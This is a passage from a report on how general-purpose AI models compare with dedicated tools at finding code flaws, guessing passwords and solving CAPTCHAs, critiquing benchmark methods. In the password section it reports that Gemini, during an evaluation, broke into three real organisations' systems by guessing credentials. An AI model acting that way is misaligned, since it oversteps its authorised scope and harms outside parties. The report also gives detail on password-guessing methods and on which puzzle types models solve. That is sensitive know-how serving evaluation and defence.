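| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 90% | 8% |

The last row is the security-trained model in which Dahiya and colleagues have a commercial interest. It did best in their test, but in the imagined project it would raise about 960 false alarms while finding 85 flaws. They argue that false alarms make the general-purpose models impractical for production use, but by the same arithmetic their own model would also be hard to use without a further check. Its lead over Codex 5.3, two more flaws found and four fewer false alarms, could easily be chance.

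Anyone repeating this calculation should start from the counts, because the F1 scores in the study match an average over the flawed and harmless classes, not the usual F1 for flaws alone. Calculating Sonnet 4.6's recall from the published F1 and precision would give 0.79, but the true figure is 0.92.

A model with this sort of recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms in such a project to be real. A test with 72 harmless functions is too small to show a rate that low. Even if a model raised no false alarms on those 72, its true rate could be up to about 4% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 400 false alarms in the imagined project. Ruling out a rate above 0.9% would take more than 300 harmless functions without a single false alarm.

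The 1% base rate is only an illustration, and a model's false positive rate may also differ between a test and a real project. The functions came from a collection that Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled in *VulnLLM-R*. Many of the harmless functions in it are repaired versions of flawed code and often differ from the flawed version by only a few lines, so they are probably harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary functions.

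But Nie and colleagues found rates just as bad on a whole project. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, or 55%. OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The researchers counted a vulnerability as found if a model flagged any function changed by the official fix. Under that rule, a program that flagged 55% of functions at random would "find" about 80% of the vulnerabilities whose fix changed two functions. High recall therefore means little unless the false alarms are also reported, as they are in this study.

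The base rate affects the precision of conventional tools too. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sampled 6,442 reports from real projects. A high share of the reports from model-based detectors were wrong, but traditional tools often produced many more warnings, and most of those were also false. The paper used Codex to judge the reports, so some verdicts may be mistaken. Still, it would be unfair to adjust only the model's precision for a realistic base rate.

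Some tests can't measure false alarms. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports results on a set that contained only vulnerable functions. Precision was therefore guaranteed to be 1.0, as the study makes clear, and a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored perfectly.

### An old model or a weak tool

Researchers often test a few models and draw conclusions about all of them. Evertz and colleagues found this error, fully or in part, in 34 of their 72 papers. The three models in the Bandit study were more than a year old when it came out in June 2026, and small enough to run on a laptop. In the same month, Tal and colleagues reported that newer Claude models found between 68% and 81% of the flaws on Snyk Code's list. Some of the difference arose because Tal and colleagues' test was easier. The applications were tiny, and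 a match only had to name the right type of flaw. On the largest application, the best model's F1 was just 40%. Even so, the two studies give very different impressions of what general-purpose models can do.

The choice of model also matters more for some flaws than for others. Philip Garabandic, lead maintainer of an open-source scanner that works with a range of models, told Help Net Security's *AgentGG* that even models run locally can find exposed keys and SQL injection risks, but that more complex flaws need a better model. A weak model's failure on complex flaws is therefore a poor guide to how a strong model would do.

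Outside researchers can't always test the strongest models. Dahiya and colleagues tried to include Mythos, then in private preview, and Claude Opus 4.8, but gave up after repeated denials on security grounds. Their results for "frontier" models therefore leave out some of the most capable models of the time.

Developers update models without renaming them, so a model's name may not identify it exactly. In 53 of the 72 papers, Evertz and colleagues couldn't tell exactly which model the researchers had used. To see how much the version matters, they repeated an experiment on detecting hate speech that had used "GPT-4". One version of GPT-4 had a recall of 82%, and another had 41%.

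Comparison with a weak tool makes the model look good. A model that beat Bandit might still lose to CodeQL, a more advanced analyser. The tool's configuration also affects the comparison. CodeQL found only two vulnerabilities across five projects when Nie and colleagues tested it, but they ran both its default checks and its extended security checks, so it is harder to blame the settings for the poor result.

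Testers should take the same care to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Yohn and colleagues gave all three models the same prompt and did not try to improve it. This makes the models simple to compare, but it can't show how well any of them could do. Testers should also pay attention to the harness. In the web-testing half of their study, Dahiya and colleagues found more than twice as many flaws when they added an expert's method to a model that already had security tools.

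### Time, money and repeated runs

A comparison can mislead when the model and the tool have unequal computing budgets. When Nie and colleagues compared their own security-trained model with fuzzers, they ran each fuzzer for 24 hours on a single processor core for each entry point into the program. The model finished each project within an hour, but it ran on far costlier hardware, an Nvidia H100, which is one of the most expensive chips for AI work. Fuzzers can use extra cores, so a comparison at equal cost might have come out differently.

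Spending more on a model doesn't always improve its score. In the Snyk study, Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting cost $0.36 per session, nearly six times as much as Opus 4.6 at medium effort. The more expensive set-up had an F1 of 69% against Snyk Code's list, compared with 75% for the cheaper one. A score at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the score at another.

Since models' answers vary, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends treating each output as a sample from a random process. Researchers would then report the average performance, how much it changes between runs, and how precisely they have measured both. A common shortcut is to run the model once at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove the randomness from its choice of words. This worked for Lunghi and colleagues with a model on their own server, because the model gave identical answers each time. The models they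 used through online services still gave varying answers, so they ran those three times and averaged the results.

Yohn and colleagues ran each model once on each project. With scores of one point or half a point, a second run could have changed the order of the models. It could also reverse some larger gaps. In the Snyk study, Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort by 1.4 points of F1, but Opus 4.7's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. A single run will also usually miss a rare success, such as the Linux flaw that o3 identified in 8 of 100 runs.

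Pooling the findings from repeated runs can also make a model look better than it is. A flaw then counts as found if it turned up in any run, which raises recall. But the pool includes the false alarms from every run, and it costs as much as all the runs combined.

### Refusals

A model that declines a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Dahiya and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security testing in two or three runs out of five, and they left it out of some web tests because it kept stopping partway. They also ran it without its reasoning mode, while the other general-purpose models could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 spent about a second on each of the 150 functions, compared with 70 seconds for Sonnet 4.6, and had the lowest accuracy, at 71%. These results are weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 could do at its best.

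How to count refusals depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a scanner can reasonably count a refusal as a failure, because it gets no result either way. For someone assessing misuse, a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its ability. If a model refuses half of its tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest, its success rate for the company is 40%. Without refusals, it might succeed at closer to 80% of all the tasks, or fewer if the ones it refused were harder.

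### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Give the exact versions of the model and the tool, with their settings, including how much text the model can read at once.
- Compare against a tool that professionals would choose for the job, and have someone who knows it set it up.
- Improve the prompt and the harness on practice material, then fix them before the test.
- Use test items that the model is unlikely to have memorised.
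- Draw up the ground truth independently of both sides, and check any extra findings by hand or with an oracle.
- Say what counts as a match: the type of flaw, the file or the exact line.
- Include plenty of harmless code, and work out precision at a realistic base rate for the tool as well as the model.
- Publish the raw counts, and leave recall blank where there was nothing to find.
- Report the time and money that each side used, including all repeated runs.
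- Run the model several times, give the spread of results, and say whether the score is an average or a pool.
- Count refusals separately from failed attempts.
- Disclose whether anyone running the test sells one of the products in it.

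## Can models guess passwords and solve CAPTCHAs as well as dedicated tools?

In the most direct published comparison, small general-purpose models guessed passwords far worse than conventional guessing tools. But the comparison has serious faults, and the strongest models remain largely untested at this task. General-purpose models solve some kinds of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, about as reliably as people do, but almost never solve others.

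### How password guessers rank their guesses

A password guesser tries likely passwords first, so it needs a way to judge which are likely. Hashcat and John the Ripper, two widely used tools, take a list of words and leaked passwords and vary each entry with handwritten rules, such as swapping letters for similar-looking digits. A Markov model estimates how likely each character is from the few characters before it. A probabilistic grammar learns how common each template is, such as six letters followed by two digits, and how common each way of filling it is. It then multiplies these probabilities to score a password. Neural networks trained on leaked passwords learn such patterns without predefined templates.

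Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, define the best success rate that any guesser could reach with G guesses per account. It is the combined share of users who have one of the G most common passwords:

λ(G) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_G

Here p₁ is the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the next most common, and so on. Nobody knows these shares exactly, but Blocki and Liu calculated upper and lower bounds from leaked data. For passwords from the web host 000webhost, the best guessers they analysed would crack at most 14% with about 8.4 million guesses per account. An attacker who knew the true shares would crack at least 39% with the same number of guesses, solely because they knew better how people choose passwords.

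The number of guesses an attacker can make, G, is small on a website that limits login attempts, perhaps 100, and far larger for someone with a stolen file of hashed passwords. Many sites now use deliberately slow hashing methods, which lower G and make the quality of each guess more important.

Newer methods have not always produced better guesses. PassGAN, published in 2019, was the first guesser built on a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces candidates and another is trained to distinguish them from real passwords. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PassGAN and five other neural guessers and tested them on eight leaks, including RockYou, 32.6 million passwords leaked from a gaming company in 2009. With 500 million guesses, PassGAN found 12% of the RockYou test passwords, while FLA, a neural guesser from 2016, found 60%.

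The conventional tools did well on some leaks. Hashcat beat every network except FLA on the two smallest, and a probabilistic grammar came within a few percentage points of FLA on the two hardest. Hashcat fell behind on the larger leaks, partly because the test stopped it after a fixed number of guesses, when it had worked through only a small part of its word list.

Password patterns also depend partly on the country. When Corrias and colleagues trained FLA on RockYou, it guessed 19% of the test passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Training it on other Taobao passwords raised that to 46%. Chinese users choose all-digit passwords more often, and a guesser trained only on American passwords ranks those too low.

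### Ten guesses at invented passwords

In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose models could guess passwords without training on leaked passwords. They generated 20,000 profiles of imaginary people, with names, birthdates, hobbies, favourite words and email addresses. They then gave each profile to three small open models, told each model it was a password guessing expert, and asked it for ten likely passwords. The table shows how often each method found the password on its first guess and within ten guesses.

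| Method | First guess | Within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic grammar | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Markov model | 12.9% | 30.4% |
| Combining personal details | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| Handwritten rules | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| Keyboard patterns | 6.5% | 17.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.00% | 1.34% |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 0.00% | 0.64% |
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.57% | 0.57% |

The weakest conventional method found more than twelve times as many passwords as the best model. Rehman and colleagues conclude that current language models, without further training, are not suitable substitutes for password-cracking tools.

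The models are too weak to support such a broad conclusion. Two have about a billion weights and Flan-T5-Small has fewer than 100 million, so all three are tiny compared with the general-purpose models of 2025. The test also capped each reply at 50 to 80 tokens, or five to eight for each of the ten guesses, including its list number. A name followed by a year can use most of that, so the models may often have run out of tokens before the tenth guess. Flan-T5-Small scored the same with one guess as with ten, which is what would happen if it usually gave only one usable guess. The study defines a measure that would help here, the share of profiles for which a model produced any guess, but leaves it out of its results tables.

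The scoring, by contrast, helped the models because it ignored capital letters and symbols, so "anna1990" would count as a match for "Anna_1990!". TinyLlama's 1.34% amounts to about 268 matches, none of them exact. A real login or hash check accepts only exact matches, and by that standard all three models scored zero. The study doesn't give separate exact-match figures for the conventional methods, whose scores may also be lower by that standard.

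Parts of the paper contradict each other. The success rate for handwritten rules is 21.9% in the table but 33.07% in the text. The methods section describes guessers based on usernames and email addresses, but the results table lists keyboard patterns, a Markov model and a grammar instead. The conclusion names Flan-T5-Small as the best model within ten guesses, although TinyLlama found more than twice as many passwords. None of these inconsistencies is nearly large enough to explain the gap between the models and the other methods, but they make the exact figures hard to trust.

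A bigger problem is that Rehman and colleagues do not explain how each imaginary person got a password. They created the profiles with Faker, a program that generates fake personal data. The passwords can't have been random strings, because no method would then find 31% of them in ten guesses. Guessing keyboard patterns alone found 17%, although such patterns are unrelated to a person's name or hobbies. A large share of the passwords must therefore have come from a short list of predictable ones.

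Results on real users' passwords suggest that the synthetic passwords in the test by Rehman and colleagues were easy to guess. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang trained language models on leaked passwords and gave them personal details of real users. Their system, PassLLM, guessed between 12.5% and 31.6% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses, depending on the dataset. In the test by Rehman and colleagues, simple conventional methods did about as well with a tenth of the guesses. The most likely explanation is that the synthetic passwords followed patterns much like those these methods use. If so, the methods had the same kind of advantage that Bandit had when Yohn and colleagues used its output as the list of correct answers.

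The study is still reasonable evidence that very small models, prompted once, can't identify which passwords people are likely to choose. It provides little evidence of how a large model would compare with a good password guesser on real passwords.

### Language models trained on leaked passwords

Language models can become strong password guessers after training on leaked passwords. This training makes them specialised tools, but comparing them with models trained only on passwords can show how much general language training contributes. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) started with GPT-2, a small general language model from 2019 that OpenAI had trained on web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million passwords from the RockYou leak. They compared it with PassGPT, which has a similar design but was trained only on passwords. The table shows the share of test passwords that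 each guesser found.

| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGAN | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 2.04% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 6.73% | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat leads narrowly at 100,000 guesses, but PassGPT+ leads from a million upwards. PassGPT+ also found 17.7% of the passwords in a separate leak from 2020, so it had learned patterns that apply beyond RockYou's users.

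Anand and colleagues attribute PassGPT+'s improvement over PassGPT to what GPT-2 had already learned from ordinary language. This is plausible, since many passwords contain words and names. But PassGPT+ also has twelve layers rather than eight, and was trained for three passes through its data rather than one. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these changes separately, so general language training may account for all of the improvement or very little of it.

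The comparison with Hashcat is also uncertain. Anand and colleagues sampled passwords from Hashcat's output. If they sampled at random, they discarded the order in which Hashcat would have tried them, and much of a guesser's usefulness comes from trying likely passwords first.

These percentages are shares of distinct passwords, not of accounts. Anand and colleagues removed every password from the test set that also appeared in the training data, which excluded most of the common ones, and counted each remaining password once, however many people used it. Blocki and Liu, who count users, estimate that an ideal attacker with 130 million guesses would crack at least 72.7% of RockYou accounts.

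The choice of test set probably also helps explain why PassGPT found 49% of RockYou test passwords in the study by Corrias and colleagues. They allowed five times as many guesses, and they removed overlapping passwords from the training data rather than the test set, so the common passwords stayed in the test.

Even a model trained to guess passwords can depend heavily on its prompt. Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, tested a small version of PassLLM with half a billion weights. With its original one-sentence prompt, it found 2.02% of a set of RockYou passwords within 20,000 guesses. The researchers then had larger models rewrite the prompt repeatedly and kept the versions that worked best, which raised the rate to 8.48%. This contradicts a claim by PassLLM's developers that the prompt's wording hardly matters.

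The larger models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, only wrote prompts and didn't guess passwords themselves. A model with 8 billion weights, running on a single graphics card, wrote a prompt that did almost as well, at 8.28%. Mazin and colleagues chose the winning prompts by their scores on the test passwords, so the best figures are probably too high. But the average across all prompts in the run with the largest models was 6.89%, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

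### How a frontier model might do

Searches of the literature found no test comparing a directly prompted frontier model with Hashcat or a trained guesser on real passwords. Such a model would have some advantages over TinyLlama. Its training data probably includes published lists of common passwords and a good deal of research on how people choose them. It could also far more reliably follow an instruction to combine a name with a birth year.

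A general-purpose model would still be an expensive way to produce guesses in bulk. If each guess took six tokens and a million tokens cost $10, a list of 100 million guesses would cost $6,000, even if the model never repeated a guess. By contrast, Anand and colleagues trained their guesser in 30 hours on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The amount of computation needed is a problem even for language models trained to guess passwords. Zou and colleagues developed methods to generate guesses with less computation, and then trained a smaller copy of their model that ran 11.5 times faster.

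A frontier model is more likely to be competitive when an attacker has only a few guesses and knows something about the person. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that language models will help with this targeted guessing by collecting personal details from social media, which users of conventional guessing tools have to do themselves. For the guessing itself, the paper proposes training a model on passwords and personal details together.

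One incident shows that a general-purpose model can guess a real password without any such preparation. During an evaluation in May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations that it had mistaken for part of the test. *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes a Google security executive as saying that the model "found public information online and guessed credentials". *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that it guessed passwords in only one of the cases. Neither account gives a success rate, and the password may have been one that any guesser would have tried early.

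*Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, tested passwords generated by the latest GPT, Claude and Gemini models. It found that all the models made predictable choices, so their passwords were weak despite looking strong. One from Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 16 characters and mixed letters, digits and symbols. The predictable choices could help someone guess a password that a model had generated, but not one that a person had chosen.

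### How general-purpose models do on CAPTCHAs

A dedicated CAPTCHA solver is often an image classifier trained on many labelled examples of one kind of puzzle, such as picking the squares that contain a traffic light. It is fast and cheap to run, but it fails when a site switches to a different puzzle, such as dragging a piece into a gap. A vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts images as well as text, can read the puzzle's instructions and attempt either kind without new training.

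How well a general-purpose model solves CAPTCHAs depends heavily on the type of puzzle. *MCA-Bench* (2025) compares general-purpose models with people on a range of types. The table shows some of its results, as the share of puzzles solved within two tries.

| Puzzle type | GPT-4o | Seed1.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow pattern | 98.0% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Letters in sequence | 84.0% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 97.0% |
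| Brightness | 52.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 87.5% |
| Sliding block | 22.0% | 18.5% | 23.0% | 95.5% |
| Jigsaw with swapped pieces | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 96.5% |

The three models come from different companies (OpenAI, ByteDance and Google), but all three do best on the two puzzle types that mainly involve recognising a shape or a letter, and worst on the two that involve working out where a piece belongs.

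Extra tries hardly help the models. GPT-4o solved 52% of the brightness puzzles within two tries and the same share within five. If each try had been independent and had the same chance of success, it would have solved about 84% within five. People improved from 87.5% within two tries to 98.5% within four, which suggests that most of their errors were slips. The models seem to have been unable to solve some puzzles at all, so limiting tries would give a site little protection against them.

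With differences this large, an average over all types depends mostly on which puzzles a benchmark includes. *CAPTURE* (2025), another benchmark for vision-language models, argues that a good test should cover both common and newly proposed CAPTCHAs and balance easy and hard puzzles. Even then, the average may be a poor guide to performance on a particular website, which might use only one or two types.

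The models in *MCA-Bench* are well over a year old, but a newer test shows a similar split. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses pictures that make sense only when the viewer combines many small parts into a whole. In a trial of 16 such CAPTCHAs, seven people and three vision-language models had to pick exactly the right tiles out of nine. People solved 66% of the puzzles and the models 21%. The models' successes all came from one of the four puzzle families, where they beat the people by 83% to 57%. They failed all 36 attempts in the other three. Four puzzles per family are too few to give precise rates, but chance is unlikely to explain that many failures without a single success.

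People also failed often, solving only 32% of the puzzles in one of the families that the models failed on. A website that used that family would turn away most of its visitors. A CAPTCHA has to be hard for programs and easy for people, and only two of the four families in this trial came close to doing both.

People also make mistakes on more ordinary CAPTCHAs, so a solver doesn't need a perfect score to pass for human. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that people solved 89.5% of its spatial reasoning puzzles and 86.4% of a set based on reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used service. In *VIPER Strike* (2026), ten people attempted 100 puzzles from each of four commercial CAPTCHA services. Their average accuracy ranged from 87.6% to 95.4%, and they took about seven seconds per puzzle.

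All these figures compare general-purpose models with people. GPT-4o scored 1% on jigsaws and 22% on sliding blocks. A classifier trained for either puzzle would probably do far better on it, but confirming that would require testing the classifier and GPT-4o on the same images.

### Why specialised data matters more for passwords

Anyone has to be able to solve a CAPTCHA without practice, so CAPTCHAs test everyday abilities, such as recognising objects and following a short instruction. Developers train general-purpose models to have these abilities. Good password guessing depends on knowing how often millions of people choose each password, which few people know. A model trained on large password leaks can learn these frequencies far more precisely than one that has only read about people's habits.

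The two tasks also require very different amounts of work. A CAPTCHA needs only one answer, and a program that solves it in seven seconds is as fast as a person, so a slow, expensive model can still be practical. Cracking a file of stolen passwords can take hundreds of millions of guesses, nearly all of them wrong, so even a little extra time or money per guess adds up. The difference is smaller when guessing passwords on a website that allows only a few login attempts, so a general-purpose model's speed would hardly matter there.

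Website owners can also change their CAPTCHAs, which makes the ability to handle many kinds of puzzle more valuable. A trained classifier is useless on a new puzzle until someone collects and labels new examples, while a general-purpose model can try it immediately. People's password habits change much more slowly. PassGPT+ was trained on passwords that leaked in 2009 and kept 79% of its success rate on the 2020 leak, so a specialised guesser can remain useful for years after training.

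A general-purpose model's breadth is an advantage only on puzzles it can solve. On a site that always uses jigsaws, a classifier trained on jigsaws would be a better tool than GPT-4o, despite GPT-4o's 98% on hollow patterns.

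## Can models find flaws in source code as well as static analysers?

The best general-purpose models of 2026 find about as many flaws in small and medium-sized web applications as a good commercial static analyser does, though not all the same ones. They usually do better than free rule-based analysers at finding published flaws in real projects, but both miss most of the flaws in the strictest tests.

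### How an analyser and a model read the same code

Static analysers that trace untrusted data through a program work from lists of sources (where the data enters), sinks (operations the data could make harmful) and sanitisers (functions that make the data safe). The analyser marks every value from a source as tainted. If the program joins a tainted value to other text, the result is tainted too. The analyser removes the mark when a value passes through a sanitiser. If a value that is still tainted reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path it took.

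People have to write these lists, and an analyser usually loses track of data that passes through a library nobody has described to it. Rules are also better at checking that a safeguard exists than that it is correct. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared static analysis with working exploits on nearly 29,000 pieces of AI-written code. The analysis missed 40% of the code that an exploit broke, including code whose input length limit was off by one.

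Some flaws break no rule at all. Suppose a dental clinic's website has this function, which shows a patient the details of an appointment:

```
@login_required
def show_appointment(request, number):
    appointment = Appointment.objects.get(id=number)
    return render(request, "appointment.html", {"appointment": appointment})
```

The number comes from the page's address, so an analyser treats it as untrusted. It reaches the database through a function that handles it as a value to look up, not as part of a command. The page also requires a login. The analyser therefore reports no flaw.

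Yet any patient who changes the number in the address can read someone else's appointment, because the function never checks whose appointment it is. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A general rule can't easily catch it, since the same lines would be correct on a page of public lectures. They are wrong here only because clinic appointments are private. A team can write a custom rule for appointments, or have a model write one, but someone first has to recognise that the rule is needed.

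A model receives the code as text, including the names and comments that a data-flow rule ignores. It can infer from the word "appointment" that the record is private, or notice that the function for cancelling an appointment does check the owner. But it isn't guaranteed to follow every path. An analyser applies its rules to every file it can read, while a model in a harness chooses which files to open and may never reach the flawed one. The model could also raise a false alarm about the function that lacks the check if the website checks ownership somewhere else.

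### Ten very small projects

Gnieciak and Szandala's C# comparison, in which GPT-4.1 found far more flaws than SonarQube, also included two stronger analysers and two more models. The counts in the table are totals across all ten projects, and each F1 score is the average of the ten project scores.

| Tool or model | Flaws found, of 63 | False alarms | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 | 2 | 0.26 |
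| CodeQL | 21 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 15 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 18 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 19 | 0.80 |

All three models beat all three analysers, but the gap between the best analyser and the models was smaller than the differences among the analysers. Snyk Code found 29 more flaws than SonarQube, and GPT-4.1 found 13 more than Snyk Code. About 74% of each tool's reports were correct for GPT-4.1 and Snyk Code, so GPT-4.1's lead came entirely from finding more flaws.

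The projects suit a model unusually well. Each is between 3,100 and 5,300 characters long, a page or two of text, so a whole project fits in one prompt and the model doesn't have to search for the relevant code. The projects also average one flaw per 670 characters, which leaves little harmless code that could cause a false alarm.

The test included some flaws that not every analyser is designed to find, such as outdated libraries. A separate tool usually finds these by comparing a project's libraries with a database of known problems. The models' prompt named outdated libraries and the other main flaw types in the test, while the analysers ran on their default settings. The study gives no results by flaw type, so it is unclear how much this helped the models.

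Some of the models' false alarms also involved libraries. Mistral Large, for example, flagged version 9.0.5 of a Microsoft database library as outdated when it was the newest version. A model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model can't determine which version is current without looking it up.

Gnieciak and Szandala also scored the models more leniently. They normally required a report to match the real problem, including its place in the file, but they waived the location requirement for the models, which gave the wrong location every time. The error hardly matters in these projects, because the average file has only about 740 characters. In a file of several thousand lines, a developer could spend a long time looking for the flaw.

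### Eleven large applications

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test on code of a more realistic size. Semgrep, which sells the analyser of the same name, chose 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines in total. It ran two coding agents on them, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini. Newer versions have long since replaced both models. Each run looked for one type of flaw, and Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 reports by hand.

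Claude Code found 46 real flaws, and 14% of its reports were right. Codex found 21, and 18% of its reports were right (see table).

| Flaw type | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR, as in the clinic example | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Bypassing a login or permission | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
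| Request forgery (making the server contact other systems) | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |

Semgrep concludes that the agents understand context but lose track of data as it moves through a program. Claude Code's results fit this pattern, though Codex's don't. Claude Code did best on IDOR and worst on SQL injection, a flaw that analysers find by following data. But ten of the 13 real IDOR flaws it found were in a single application, where all ten of its IDOR reports were right. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 IDOR reports (6%) were right, no better than its record on SQL injection.

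The prompt probably added to the false alarms. According to the prompt, someone had reported several flaws of the given type in the application, and the agent had to find them all. This could lead an agent to keep reporting flaws even where there are none.

A precision of 14% is poor, but Semgrep gives no figures for its own analyser on the same applications, and conventional analysers can be just as noisy. Pellew and Raza cite an industry study that classified 91% of 2,166 analyser findings as noise, and NIST evaluations in which only 8% to 30% of warnings were relevant to security, depending on the tool and the language. Like any search for undiscovered flaws, the test also can't measure recall.

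Semgrep also ran the IDOR search three times on each of three applications. On one of them, identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that the harness causes some of this variation. When a model has read more text than it can hold, the harness replaces some of it with a summary, which may omit details such as the name of a function.

The main Claude Code runs cost $114, or about $2.50 for each real flaw. That excludes the time researchers spent rejecting its 284 false alarms, which was probably the larger expense.

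### One hundred flawed Android samples

*Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024. Nine of them examined 100 samples of Android code, ten for each entry in a standard list of mobile security risks. These nine found between 30 and 81 of the flaws, while two rule-based analysers, Bearer and MobSFscan, found 29 and 12 respectively.

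All 100 samples were vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms. The other two models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, called every sample vulnerable, but that means little without a measure of false alarms. Each named the right type of flaw in only 57 samples. Code Llama, which scored 81, gave a valid explanation and fix for only 44 of the 90 samples where this was possible, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

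Two other details of the test favoured the models. The analysers could not check ten of the samples, which were libraries with known flaws, so their scores are effectively out of 90. Half of the samples came with comments about the flaw. The models could read these comments unless Kouliaridis and colleagues removed them first, while the analysers' rules would have ignored them.

The gap between the models and the analysers varied by type of risk. Neither analyser found any of the ten flaws in authentication and authorisation, while the nine models found 4.3 on average. On weak cryptography, Bearer found 7 and the models averaged 7.2. This is probably because weak cryptography often appears as a call to a function known to be outdated, which is easy to put in a rule, whereas a missing permission check leaves no such call to detect.

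Performance on one set of samples did not reliably predict performance on another. On a larger Android collection labelled by scanners, Qwen 2.5 flagged 20% of the vulnerable samples and Llama 3.3 flagged 35%. Kouliaridis and colleagues think the samples, often less than a line long, were too short for the models to judge.

### Published flaws in real projects

A published flaw with an official fix gives researchers a ground truth independent of both the model and the analyser. Trent Security, which sells an AI security agent, used 28 such flaws from the CWE-Bench collection, according to a second-hand summary by the website Clawdbytes. Trent ran each tool three times per flaw. DeepSource, a code-review company, used 165 flaws from the public OpenSSF CVE Benchmark.

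| Test and measure | General-purpose models | Rule-based analysers |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench: right type of flaw, anywhere in the project | Claude Code 65% | Semgrep about 43% |
| CWE-Bench: right type and right file | Claude Code 8.7%, Codex 1.8% | Semgrep and CodeQL about 3.6% each |
| OpenSSF benchmark: F1 | Codex 77.7%, Claude Code 62.4% | Semgrep, free edition 36.7% |

The scores in the two CWE-Bench rows depend heavily on what counts as a match. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, usually reported the right type of flaw somewhere in the project but seldom in the file that the developers later repaired, so most of its apparent successes were about other code. In the strict row, 3.6% is one flaw out of 28 and 8.7% is between two and three, so Claude Code's lead over the analysers is too small to mean much. The strict measure can also reject a near miss, as in one project where Claude Code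 examined the right file but gave the flaw the wrong name.

DeepSource's figures show a much clearer lead for the models. But the flaws and their fixes were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Semgrep's free edition also lacks the paid version's cross-file analysis.

Another vendor, Fluid Attacks, got nearly the opposite result. Moya, in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, reports that Codex and Claude Code missed nine in ten of 100 real flaws, which the company had mixed with 100 harmless decoys. (SAST, or static application security testing, is the industry's name for static analysis.) The company's own AI scanner caught 72%. The vendor's own product came first on the main measure in all three of these tests, so the results for other companies' tools call for some caution.

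*AgenticVulHunter* (2026) presents a new security agent and tests it on a benchmark called SCRBench, where Claude 4.5 and the static analysers all scored low. On a combined measure, a simple set-up around Claude 4.5 scored 6.9%, Semgrep 3.7%, Snyk 0.9% and CodeQL 0.6%. The new agent scored 18.4%.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 500 published flaws from 290 projects. The researchers, most of whom worked at Cisco, gave 27 models and four static analysers a general description of a type of weakness and asked which files in a project contained it. The best F1 score among the models and analysers was only 0.229. For 38.4% of the flaws, no model named a correct file.

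That score partly reflects strict marking. A fully correct answer had to name every code file that the official fix changed, typically three, so a model that named only the file with the essential mistake would have an F1 of 0.5. Each model also had only 15 commands to search a project. However, the score was low even though many of the flaws could have been in the models' training data, since only 21 of the 500 became public in 2026.

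Priyanshu and colleagues then repeated the task on the repaired versions of the projects, where the right answer was to report nothing. Some of the systems that were good at finding flawed files still reported files in the repaired versions, so a developer could not rely on them to check a repair.

### Which flaws suit rules and which suit models

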